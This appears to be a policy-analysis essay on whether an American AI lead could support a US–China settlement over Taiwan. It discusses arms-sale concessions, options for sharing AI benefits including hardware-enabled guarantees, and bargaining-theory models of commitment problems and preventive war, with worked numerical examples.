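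In *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales*, Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the delay will encourage Beijing to ask for more and make officials in Tokyo, Canberra, Manila and Seoul wonder whether their own security is negotiable. In May Taiwan's legislature approved a special budget that covered the $14 billion package, after a struggle with Kuomintang members who wanted to pay only for weapons that Washington had formally approved. Doshi adds that if the weapons never come, those members will have been right, and the next defence budget will be harder to pass.

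Doshi wants Washington to stop bargaining with arms sales, whereas the Hoover commentary would let Washington slow the sales if China eased its military pressure. Even by the commentary's logic, the 2026 delay was poorly designed. Washington should have named the Chinese action it wanted and said when the package would go ahead without it.

Trump never offered the hold as a formal concession, so Beijing did not have to promise anything in return, but it has begun to treat the hold as something it is owed. Glaser and Munk write that China takes the delay as proof that it has a say in when sales happen, and that the longer Washington waits to lift the hold, the angrier China will be. They recommend resuming sales with a small batch. If a dominant United States did the same, it could give away a valuable term for nothing and then be accused of cheating when it resumed sales.

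### Troops, trainers and the commitment itself

The United States withdrew its forces from Taiwan in 1979, but small groups of Americans now train soldiers there, as President Tsai Ing-wen confirmed in 2021. Washington could bring these trainers home quickly, although Beijing would struggle to check that none had returned as tourists or contractors. Washington could also send fewer warships through the Taiwan Strait, which anyone can observe. Wider limits on American forces in Japan or the Philippines would involve those governments and might conflict with the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires Washington to keep the capacity to resist force against the island.

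The value of such limits would depend on technology. If the United States could defend Taiwan with long-range missiles and drones launched from far out in the Pacific, keeping a few hundred trainers off the island would hardly affect the outcome of a war. Beijing would then want limits on weapons rather than places, and limits on weapons are much harder to verify.

The largest term Washington could offer is to end its commitment to defend Taiwan against a Chinese attack. The political scientist Charles Glaser made the best-known case for this in *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (*International Security*, 2015). In return, he proposed, China would settle its disputes in the South China and East China Seas peacefully and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia.

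He reasoned that Taiwan matters far more to China than to American security, and that China's growing strength was making the commitment riskier every year. Ending the commitment would remove the most likely cause of war between the two countries and might calm the rest of their rivalry. Asking for concessions in return would also test China's aims, because a China that wanted only Taiwan should find the bargain attractive, while one that wanted to push the United States out of Asia would probably refuse it.

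Bonnie Glaser and the historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2011. They thought Beijing would take the concession as a sign of American weakness and that allies would lose confidence. Doshi's essay adds that factories in Taiwan now make nearly all AI chips, an objection Charles Glaser could not have weighed in 2015. An abandoned Taiwan might also try to build nuclear weapons, as it did in secret until American pressure ended the programme in 1988.

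Charles Glaser wanted a bargain because China was becoming too strong to resist without great losses or risk. If an AI lead reversed that trend, the United States could defend Taiwan with fewer losses and less risk, and his main reason for giving it up would disappear. The worry about looking weak would fade too, since nobody would think a dominant country had been forced to concede. Washington might have new reasons to bargain, such as preventing a desperate Chinese attack or getting China to accept limits on its AI. But the moral objection would be stronger than it was in 2015, because Washington would be handing over 23 million people it could easily protect.

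### Why concede anything?

Kuo and colleagues argue that the case for concessions wrongly assumes China and Taiwan are in a security dilemma. In a security dilemma, two governments want only to defend themselves, but each sees the other's defences as a threat, so both keep arming. Assurances can help in that situation. But Taiwan is not planning to attack China and could not do so successfully, while China has rehearsed encircling the island and fired missiles over it. Beijing wants unification, and Kuo and colleagues expect that if Washington gives way on words or weapons, Beijing will accept the concession and find something else provocative.

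Events in 2026 lend this some support. In September, with new arms sales already on hold, Xi was reportedly preparing to ask for a pause in deliveries from earlier sales too. That looks like Beijing raising its demands after a concession, though it may only be repeating an old one, since it has objected to all such sales for decades.

The argument is weaker against a deal with a dominant United States. Kuo and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether China and the United States are in a security dilemma. Even if China has nothing to fear from Taiwan's army, it would have a great deal to fear from a United States that could disarm China. An assurance about American intentions could address that fear even if Xi's ambitions for Taiwan never changed. To accept the terms, Beijing would only have to prefer them to what it could get by fighting, which might be very little.

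That gives Washington a reason to offer assurances about its own conduct, such as a status-quo guarantee, before offering anything that weakens Taiwan's defences. Taiwan would then still have its weapons if China turned out to want more than safety.

### The president can grant almost anything, for a while

An American president could deliver most of these terms alone. Presidents choose what to say about Taiwan, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the president alone decides which foreign states the United States recognises. A president can also move troops, call trainers home and, as Trump has shown, block an arms sale by not sending a notice to Congress.

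Nearly all of this lasts only as long as the president wants it to. Trump could end the hold on the $14 billion package tomorrow by sending the notice. In their first week, a successor could revive the sales, drop the word "opposes" from official speeches and send the trainers back. The Foreign Policy Research Institute doubts that any changes from Trump's term would last long, since the next president might return to a more conventional policy. Beijing has already seen how much depends on who is president. Biden said more than once that the United States would defend Taiwan, while Trump, asked in May whether it would, said he was the only person who knew.

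Congress can make concessions harder to grant and therefore harder to withdraw. The Taiwan Relations Act requires the president and Congress to decide which arms to provide "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan". A cap on arms sales agreed with Beijing would conflict with that requirement. A president could get around it by finding each year that Taiwan already had enough arms, but the finding would bind nobody afterwards. Congress would have to amend the Act to make a cap permanent, and a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

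Neither seems likely soon. Both parties have long supported Taiwan, and most career officials do too. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, a House committee called for limits on investment in China's aerospace industry, and a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. However, Congress can more easily stop a president from selling arms than make one sell them. No vote in 2026 released the package Congress had cleared in January. A bill requiring the notice would probably need two-thirds of both houses to survive a veto.

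Beijing could accept a quick concession from a president, knowing that the next one might cancel it, or hold out for a law that Congress would probably refuse to pass. A president could also quickly announce an end to the US commitment to Taiwan. A successor could reverse that decision just as fast, but not after Chinese forces had taken the island, so the announcement would give Beijing a reason to attack before the next election.

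Chinese officials appear to be adapting to this. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing now prefers to deliver what it has promised in stages. This is reasonable with a partner who may change course, and it suits small, repeated exchanges better than a single settlement. For example, Washington could go a few months without arms-sale notices in return for a few months without large Chinese exercises.

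### Taiwan's voters have not signed

Washington can make promises only about its own actions, and Taiwan's government could still hold a referendum, change its constitution or build more of its own missiles and drones. Taipei would depend on a dominant United States for protection, so Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection if Taiwan broke the terms. But using the threat to push Taiwan into talks would break another of the Six Assurances, and Taiwan's voters might react by electing a candidate who promised to resist.

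Beijing might hope for a friendlier government instead. Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the Kuomintang, met Xi in April 2026 and spoke of upholding the 1992 Consensus and opposing independence, in language close to Xi's own. Several politicians more likely to become the party's next presidential candidate have kept their distance from her. In October 2015 the party replaced Hung Hsiu-chu as its candidate for the 2016 election after she took similar positions and her polling collapsed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that Taiwan's voters clearly and steadily prefer the status quo. A Kuomintang president could probably reopen talks with Beijing and might slow purchases of American arms, but could not deliver unification.

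The latest vote gave Beijing no such opening. In local elections on November 28, Lai's party won 10 of 22 cities and counties, the Kuomintang won 11 and an independent won one, according to Wu (2026) in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*. Chen Shihmin, a political scientist in Taipei, called the result a modest victory that would help Lai's party unite behind him in 2028. Local issues such as welfare mattered more than China in these elections, so the results are weak evidence about what voters would accept in a deal.

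Taiwanese trust in Washington is a separate problem. In a survey by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, 34 percent of respondents considered the United States a credible country, down from 45 percent in 2021. Sixty percent saw arms sales as a sign of American commitment. If Washington traded the sales away, some people in Taiwan might seek the best terms they could get from Beijing, and others might decide they had nothing left to lose by declaring independence. Washington could not be sure which group would win Taiwan's next presidential election, which is due in January 2028, a year before the next American president takes office.

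## What could shared AI benefits contain, and would they buy agreement on Taiwan?

Beijing knows that a president could withdraw most of the terms on Taiwan within weeks. Race advocates could also offer Beijing a share of what AI produces. If that share were large and lasting, Beijing might accept terms on Taiwan that it would otherwise refuse.

Research on sharing AI's benefits is mostly about helping poorer countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) divide the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They suggest in one short passage that an extremely dominant United States might offer its rivals restricted and conditional benefits, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect this to be politically harder and more dangerous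 than helping poor countries.

In *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), Michel Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. He admits that the line is blurry, since a very large payment that nobody can take back starts to resemble power-sharing. He also doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing advanced AI.

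### What there is to share

| What Washington could share | Could it cut this off later? | Would it add to Chinese military power? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments yes, past payments only if they sit where Washington can freeze them | Indirectly, since money buys weapons |
| Medicines and other products | New deliveries yes, published recipes no | Little |
| Use of models run on American computers | Within minutes | Some, though the operator can watch and block |
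| Chips | Replacements yes, delivered chips probably not | A great deal |
| Model weights | No | A great deal, but less as the model ages |
| A share in control | An adviser's seat yes, a veto built into hardware only with difficulty | Not directly, but a veto would limit American power |

Money is the most flexible benefit, but the sums would have to be enormous. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that in 2023. If the United States gave that share to China alone, China would receive about $200 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of its GDP. A dominant United States might be several times richer than it is now, but Congress would still have to vote every year to pay a defeated rival.

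A public fund could instead hold shares in AI companies and pay China a dividend, so the payments would grow with the industry. Beijing would want to know where the fund kept its assets, because Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Medicines would be the easiest benefit to share, and Amodei has said he could imagine selling cures to autocracies. Once Chinese manufacturers know how to make a drug, Washington cannot take the knowledge back. But China might get most new medicines through ordinary trade, and Beijing is unlikely to give up much for something it expects to be able to buy.

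Access to American models would be a bigger change. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded China from their services. Justen lists ways to limit what a foreign user gets. The provider could offer a narrow model for healthcare instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations old. It could also filter the answers, slow the model down or monitor how people use it. Each limit makes sharing safer for Washington but less valuable to Beijing. Monitoring would be a particular problem, because a Chinese ministry would hardly enter confidential plans into a system where Americans could read them.

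### Who holds the switch?

Ten years into a deal, Chinese hospitals and factories might run on American models. If the two countries then quarreled over Chinese ships inspecting freighters near Taiwan, Washington could threaten to switch off the models until the ships went home. Dennis and colleagues warn about this kind of coercion, in which an arrangement at first benefits the recipient but gives the provider leverage once the recipient depends on it. China could protect itself by keeping its own models in use, but it would then gain less from the American ones.

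Washington has good reason to want the ability to cut off the advanced AI it supplies to China. No American government would continue the supply if China invaded Taiwan, and the threat of losing it might help prevent an invasion. But a newly elected American government could also cut off the supply even if China had kept its word. Beijing would therefore want benefits that Washington could cut off only if China broke the agreement.

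Chips and model weights avoid this problem but create another. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run as many copies as they like. China could remove the model's safeguards, use it to design weapons, or set it to work on Chinese AI research. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and tempts the trailing country to start racing again. Sharing chips and weights would reassure Beijing most, but it would also reduce the American lead that made the deal possible.

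Giving China older model weights would soften the dilemma. If the American lead were very wide, a model two generations old might still be far better than anything China had, and Washington could give it away without losing much. However, China would soon want newer models, and Washington could refuse to send them, even though it could not take back those it had already delivered. Any benefit that depends on continued deliveries can be cut off in this way.

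Washington could also share tools that mainly help with defence, such as systems for detecting new diseases. It already gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions. Such tools would be useful to China but would not make it safe from the United States. Some would also be hard to share safely, because a program that finds weaknesses in Chinese computer networks so that engineers can repair them could find weaknesses in American networks too.

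### Could hardware solve it?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible way around the dilemma. An AI chip would carry a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant case, that would enforce agreed rules about what the chip may do. Washington could put one of its models on such chips in China. Chinese officials could use the model in private but could not see or copy its weights, and Washington could not withdraw it.

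Both governments would have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take seriously the possibility that one side might hide a weakness in the design, citing the suspicion that America's National Security Agency planted flaws in two American encryption standards. One of their remedies is to use two processors, one made by each bloc, and to lock the device if their outputs differ. That would make it hard for either side to fake a result. But it might not reassure Beijing about losing access, because the United States could use a hidden trigger in its processor to make the outputs differ and lock the device.

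Washington would worry about the opposite risk, that China might extract the model. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000). But they also note that a thief may need to break into only one device to extract a powerful model, and the same test has a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single doctored chip. The test also wouldn't detect tampering after delivery, so the case would have to withstand years of attempts by Chinese engineers.

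Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the Chinese army could ask the model for help. The chip might block military requests, but somebody would have to define them in advance, and the definition would have to work without anyone in Washington seeing how China used the model.

A share in control would address the American lead more directly. The same hardware could be used to require approval from several governments for a large new training run, which would give China a veto over the next American model. This is power-sharing in Justen's sense, and it would probably reassure Beijing more than any amount of money. But the United States would need China's permission to continue even after winning the race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an AI project run by the United States and its allies, but considers adversaries unlikely to join. It suggests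 reassuring them with inspections and shared information instead. Inspectors could warn Beijing that a dangerous model was coming, but they could not stop it.

### What happened to the chip sales

Washington's record on advanced chip exports is evidence of how steadily it might supply China. The United States imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts that Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the rules, and that the Trump administration banned exports of that chip too in April 2025. In July the administration said it would allow H20 sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump opened the Chinese market to the much stronger H200. The November 2026 rule tightened access again, on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

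The reversals from April 2025 on all happened in less than 20 months and under one president. A Chinese company that planned a data centre around the H20 in March 2025 would have lost its supplier in April and been told in July that it could have that supplier back. Washington had never promised China a steady supply, so it did not break its word. But Beijing would reasonably expect the same fights over trade and security to affect any benefits in a future deal, especially if a president could change those benefits without Congress.

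Beijing also doubts that it fully controls the chips it has already bought. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied this. The regulator may have wanted to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, but Beijing would have the same suspicion about any American hardware with a guarantee processor inside.

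There is some disagreement about how much military power chips would add. The Cairo Review's essay argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army, and that Washington's justification for the controls is based on misunderstandings. That may be true of the companies' business today, but it matters less for a settlement, because a government can put a civilian data centre to military use fairly quickly.

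China can also withhold supplies. By May 2025 it had answered the American controls with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which American manufacturers need. As long as each side can hurt the other, China can more easily accept a benefit that the United States could revoke. But a dominant United States might use AI to find substitutes or open new mines, and China would then lose some of this protection.

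### What Atoms for Peace delivered

Aschenbrenner's model for sharing is the nuclear bargain. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other materials to an international agency for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 but never became the large store of nuclear fuel he had described. Countries mostly got their reactors, fuel and training directly from the United States and other suppliers.

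The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later formalised the exchange. Countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections gained a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised in return to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The suppliers delivered a lot of technology, sometimes with bad results. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. Progress on disarmament has been much poorer. American and Soviet arsenals shrank a great deal after the 1980s, but the Quincy Institute notes that the agreements limiting existing arsenals have since ended, with no replacements in sight. Dennis and colleagues add that the treaty's lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious.

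India also learned that the benefits could be revoked. In 1963 Washington agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. After India's test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that barred such exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. The Americans had an understandable reason for changing the terms, but they did so 15 years into the contract. India refused, and the American shipments stopped, but India kept the reactors and France took over the supply in 1982. If the United States had a large lead in AI, China would have no alternative supplier.

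Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there would be as many as 25 by the 1970s. Alliances, cost and American pressure explain part of the difference, so nobody can say how much the sharing contributed.

### Paying a state not to arm

A country that gives up a weapons programme in exchange for benefits has to wonder why the benefits would continue. In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019), the political scientist William Spaniel works out when they would by modelling two states that bargain repeatedly. One state could build nuclear weapons at a cost, and the other wants to prevent this.

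In a hypothetical example, the two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The state that could build a bomb gets 30 without it and would get 50 with it, but building would cost it the equivalent of 8 a year. It therefore does at least as well by not building if its rival gives it 42. Over the long run the rival also prefers this, since it keeps 58 instead of 50. The rival keeps giving 42 because the other state would start building if the offer fell back to 30, and the other state has no reason to build while it receives 42. The two are dividing the 8 a year they save by not having a weapons programme.

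A state that could build a bomb gets concessions only between two extremes. If the bomb would shift power so much that the rival would rather attack than make concessions, the threat of attack stops the programme and the rival concedes nothing. The rival also concedes nothing if building is so expensive that the state would not do it anyway. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a plain-language account of an early version of this argument, points out that a state can therefore lose by having a programme that is too cheap. It does best when building is affordable but unattractive.

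The deal also fails if the state expects to lose its ability to build. The rival would like to promise permanent payments, but in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel (2016) argues that it will stop paying once the state can no longer respond by building. Knowing this, the state builds while it can. In *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, Spaniel (2019) applies similar reasoning to the Soviet bomb of 1949. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to attack the Soviet programme, but Moscow feared that Washington might be willing to attack later, so it built the bomb before then.

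Once the AI race is over, China's own programme might be too far behind to threaten anyone, or the United States might be able to destroy it. In either case, the model gives Washington no reason to offer China a share of the benefits. Aschenbrenner's deal would weaken Beijing further, because nonproliferation would remove whatever ability it still had to build its own AI.

China could try to keep that ability by halting its AI programme without dismantling it, as Justen suggests, so that it could restart if Washington cheated. This would work better for nuclear weapons than for AI. A bomb built after a five-year pause can still destroy a city, but a country that pauses its AI research for that long may be too far behind to catch up. China's threat to restart would therefore weaken every year, and Washington would have less reason to keep sharing the benefits.

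The AI case differs in two other ways. In Spaniel's basic model, each state can see whether the other is building weapons, but software and rented computers are harder to monitor than a uranium plant. China could also use chips it received for stopping its AI programme to restart it, whereas food aid can't be used to make a bomb.

The model leaves out other reasons Washington might still have to share AI benefits. Washington might want Chinese cooperation against terrorists with AI-designed diseases, or fear what a desperate nuclear power would do. Those reasons could last longer than China's ability to compete. But they would not determine how much Washington shared, and it could decide each year that less was enough.

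### Would Beijing sell its claim?

Even a reliable benefit might not win concessions on Taiwan, arguably because the island is indivisible. Two companies disputing $10 million can settle on $6 million, but Taiwan either belongs to the People's Republic or does not. China's constitution calls Taiwan sacred territory and makes unification a duty of the whole Chinese people. A leader who accepted money to give it up would look like a traitor, and a larger payment might only make the scandal worse. A government that plans across generations also has little reason to trade a permanent claim for benefits that may last ten years.

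In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) doubts that indivisibility explains many wars. He argues that most disputes have several parts, and that states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Fearon adds that if an issue has only two possible outcomes, states could in principle take turns or draw lots. *Issue Indivisibility*, on Spaniel's teaching site Game Theory 101, reaches the same conclusion and uses control of an island as an example of an issue that states cannot split.

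Fearon's third example is less encouraging. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, but the two countries went to war that year. Fearon says nationalism has made territory much harder to trade than it was when princes bought and sold it. He argues that the obstacle usually lies in domestic politics rather than in the land itself.

A political obstacle in China may be as hard for a negotiator to move as an inherent one. But politics can change, and the Communist Party has more influence than most governments over what its public hears. It has also compromised on territory before. In its border settlement with Tajikistan, China accepted roughly 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed. However, few Chinese people had heard of that claim, while every Chinese schoolchild learns about Taiwan.

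The Taiwan dispute is also about more than sovereignty. Beijing's own formula of "one country, two systems" separates formal sovereignty from who runs the island day to day. The two sides can argue separately about Taiwan's army, its seat in international organisations and the presence of foreign troops. Time may be the easiest part to divide, because Beijing could make a time-limited promise, like the one Lieberthal proposed, and tell its public that it had given up nothing.

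American dominance could reduce what Beijing would have to be offered to keep the peace. On Fearon's reasoning, a settlement has to be worth more to Beijing than fighting, but it can be worth much less than Taiwan itself. Suppose Beijing values the island at 100 and expects to lose 30 by fighting, whether or not it wins. With an even chance of winning, war would be worth 20 to Beijing (half of 100, minus 30), so it would want a settlement worth at least that much. If American AI cut Beijing's chance of winning to one in ten, war would be worth minus 20, and Beijing should prefer peace even if it were offered nothing in return.

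But Beijing can also wait, keep its claim and hope that the balance changes again. It would give up fairly little by promising not to use force while force was unlikely to succeed, so shared benefits might well persuade it to make that promise. Renouncing the claim would be nearly as great a sacrifice as ever. It would also be a poor exchange, because Beijing could hardly revive a claim it had publicly abandoned, while Washington could stop the benefits the following year.

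## Why do shifts in power make promises hard to believe?

Washington might stop paying Beijing even if every American who signed the deal meant to keep it. Political scientists' theory of why this happens starts from a puzzle about war in general.

### Why fight when a deal is cheaper?

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer losses worth 20 whoever wins. Each country's reservation value, the least it will accept instead of fighting, is therefore 30 (half of 100, minus 20). Both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30 to war, so they could settle on 50–50, 60–40 or anything else in that range. If one country had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would insist on at least 70, but the other would still do better to concede that much than to fight and probably lose.

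In his 1995 article, Fearon finds two convincing reasons why sensible governments might go to war instead of reaching a deal. The lack of a world government to stop wars does not explain much, and neither does the attacker's expectation of gaining more than it lost, because the attacker could have made the same gains with smaller losses through a deal.

One reason is that governments keep secrets and have a motive to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan knew it was stronger than Russia believed, because it had good spies and had recently reformed its army. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. An American government with a secret AI weapon would face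 a similar problem, because showing Beijing the weapon might teach China how to defend against it.

The other reason is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a particular deal to war, but one side will later have reason to break it, and the other knows this.

Even if Taiwan is indivisible, drawing lots could give each side the same chance of getting the island as a war would, without anyone dying. The idea sounds absurd mainly because no one expects the loser to accept the result. The political scientist Robert Powell therefore concludes in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too.

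### Fearing the peace

A preventive war is one that a country starts now because it expects to do worse if it fights later. Fearon points out that a country's decline isn't enough to explain such a war, though people often assume it is. The rising country does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to the declining country in return for peace.

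In his model, the rising country may be unable to concede enough to prevent a war. Each year it proposes how to settle the dispute, and the declining country either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war gets its way permanently. Both countries know that the balance of power will shift next year. The rising country will then offer only enough to prevent a war, and its weaker opponent will settle for less. The rising country might promise today to be more generous, but nobody could make it keep the promise. The most it can credibly offer is to concede everything this year. If that is not enough, the declining country attacks.

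On this account, the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. A dominant United States could recognise Taiwan and station troops there without using force, leaving Beijing to decide whether to start a war it would almost certainly lose.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing army even though Russia might never have attacked them. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, which might have broken up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but Austria-Hungary would have had no way to enforce the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

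In the model, the stronger government asks for more because it can now get more. Neither government has become greedier, and each understands the other perfectly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to an American AI lead and distinguish the problem it describes from the risk that American leaders, or their aims, will change. Beijing would have to worry about both, because the president who signed a deal would be tempted to demand more once the United States was dominant, and a different president would take office within a few years.

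China also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later, however bad its chances, the United States could not use its new strength to demand more, and China would have no reason to attack early. The Anti-Secession Law may be partly an attempt to make such a commitment. But Chinese leaders interpret the law themselves and could interpret it differently if a war looked hopeless.

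### A worked example

Suppose that complete say over Taiwan's future is worth 1 a year to China, and that a partial say is worth proportionally less. Suppose also that China's discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a benefit next year is worth 0.9 times as much as the same benefit today, and one in two years 0.81 times as much. Complete say forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Suppose a war would do China 1 unit of harm, and that China's chance of winning is 50 percent this year but an American AI lead will cut it to 10 percent from next year onwards.

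If China fights now, it can expect 4 (half of 10, minus 1).

If China stays at peace, it can get at most everything in dispute this year, which is worth 1. Next year a war would be worth nothing to China (10 percent of 10, minus 1), so the United States could offer it nothing and China would still not fight. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, which is less than war is worth this year, so China fights now.

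Both countries would do better with a lasting deal than with war. If the United States could bind itself to give China 45 percent of the say over Taiwan every year, China would get 4.5 in total and the United States would keep 5.5, and each would have more than it could expect from fighting now. But next year the United States could stop giving China anything, and China would have no good response.

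The result changes with the size and speed of the shift and with the cost of war.

| China's chance of winning after this year | Cost of war to China | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent from next year | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 45 percent from next year | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 10 percent from next year | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |
| Falls 5 points a year, to 10 percent in eight years | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |

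If China's chance of winning falls only to 45 percent, a war next year would still be worth 3.5 to it, so the United States would have to keep offering at least that much. Peace can then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. With a war cost of 1, China fights now if its chance will fall below about 43 percent next year.

A large decline in power need not cause a war if it is slow. If China's chance of winning a war falls from 50 to 10 percent over eight years, each year's loss is small enough that the United States can make up for it within that year. The United States would have to give China 85 percent of the say over Taiwan in the first year, whereas 40 percent a year would be enough if the balance of power were not changing.

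If China's losses from war exceed 4, peace holds even after the sudden fall to 10 percent, because fighting now is worth less to China than the single good year the United States can reliably offer.

Fearon's general condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rising country's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining country's cost of war. In the first row of the table, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the right side is 0.01. The formula assumes that a later war would be worth at least zero to the declining country. That assumption fails in the third row, which requires comparing the two options directly.

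Patience makes war more likely, because a party that gives more weight to the future loses more by waiting. If China counted next year's benefits at half their value, having complete say forever would be worth 2, and a war now would be worth nothing (half of 2, minus 1). China would then accept one good year instead of fighting, whatever came after it.

### How big a shift is too big?

In Fearon's model the rising country makes all the offers, which lets it demand very favorable terms later. Powell's condition for war does not depend on who makes the offers. He takes the total value of what the countries are dividing and subtracts what each could secure by fighting. The remainder is the bargaining surplus, the amount they save by staying at peace. War follows if one country's power grows by more than this surplus in a single period, or δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)], where B is the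 total value and M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining countries could each secure by fighting.

Suppose that the United States would also lose 1 by going to war. Today each country could secure 4 of the total of 10 by fighting, which leaves a surplus of 2. Next year the United States could secure 8 (90 percent of 10, minus 1), which is worth 7.2 today. Its power grows by 3.2, more than the surplus, so war follows.

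In the same example, an American promise could be worth more to China if a later war would cost the United States more. From next year the United States could get 8 by fighting, so it would never accept less, and the most it could credibly leave China is 2. Peace is then worth at most 2.8 to China (1 + 0.9 × 2), less than the 4 China could get by fighting now. If a later war would cost the United States 3, the United States could get only 6 by fighting, so it could credibly leave China as much as 4. Peace could then be worth 4.6, and China would have no reason to fight. If a later war would cost the United States nothing, the United States could credibly leave China only 1.

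Dominance therefore makes American promises harder to believe, because the United States would be more likely to win a war and would suffer less in fighting one. Its promises would be more believable if China could still hurt it badly. This is one reason the survival of China's nuclear deterrent matters so much to a deal.

The table may make peace look too fragile, because it is based on a one-time loss from war, which hardly matters to a country that cares a lot about the future. Powell also considers wars that permanently destroy part of what the two countries are fighting over. If a war destroys a fifth of the value, a patient country attacks only if its chance of winning will fall by more than 25 percentage points. If the war destroys a third, its chance must fall by more than 50 points, which is impossible for a country that starts with even odds. A war that ruined Taiwan's cities and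 chip plants might easily destroy a third of the island's economic value. But much of what Beijing wants from Taiwan is political, and Chinese leaders might value sovereignty over a ruined island almost as much as sovereignty over an intact one.

### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out nuclear weapons. Suppose one in 20 such wars became nuclear, and China counted a nuclear war as a loss of 100, ten times the value of Taiwan. The expected loss from fighting would rise by 5. War now would then be worth minus 1, so China would stay at peace even with the sudden shift.

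However, the example also assumes that the worst peace is one in which China has no say over Taiwan. If Chinese leaders thought that a dominant United States would overthrow them, peace could be far worse for them than that, and a very dangerous war might look better. Patell and Guest call this fear "trampling". Because of this fear, a promise about the Communist Party's survival matters for peace over Taiwan, even if it does not mention the island.

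In the example, China is certain that the shift is coming, but Patell and Guest point out that a real rival may doubt that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other governments. These doubts make war less likely. If the shift will happen next year or not at all, and war does China 1 unit of harm, China fights only if it puts the chance of the shift above about one in six. If war does 3 units of harm, the threshold is 44 percent. An American promise might then be worth making even if Beijing only half believed it. Beijing might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

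The most doubtful assumption, at least for Taiwan, is that a war settles the matter permanently. If China took the island in 2027 and the United States became dominant in 2029, Washington could demand it back. Suppose that China, having won, would hold Taiwan for a year and then have only some probability of keeping it permanently. With a war cost of 1, fighting now would be better for China than the one good year of peace only if that probability were above one in three. AI would therefore be a weaker reason for Beijing to attack Taiwan, unless the attack also slowed American AI down. That makes the island's chip plants important, along with American data centres, which China could try to sabotage without attacking Taiwan.

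Fearon and Powell mostly treat a country as if it were one person. But Powell also describes a government that may lose power at home if it keeps the peace. Its leaders may prefer a war that leaves the country poorer, as long as winning would help them stay in office. A Chinese leader could therefore lose power by accepting a peace that is good for China.

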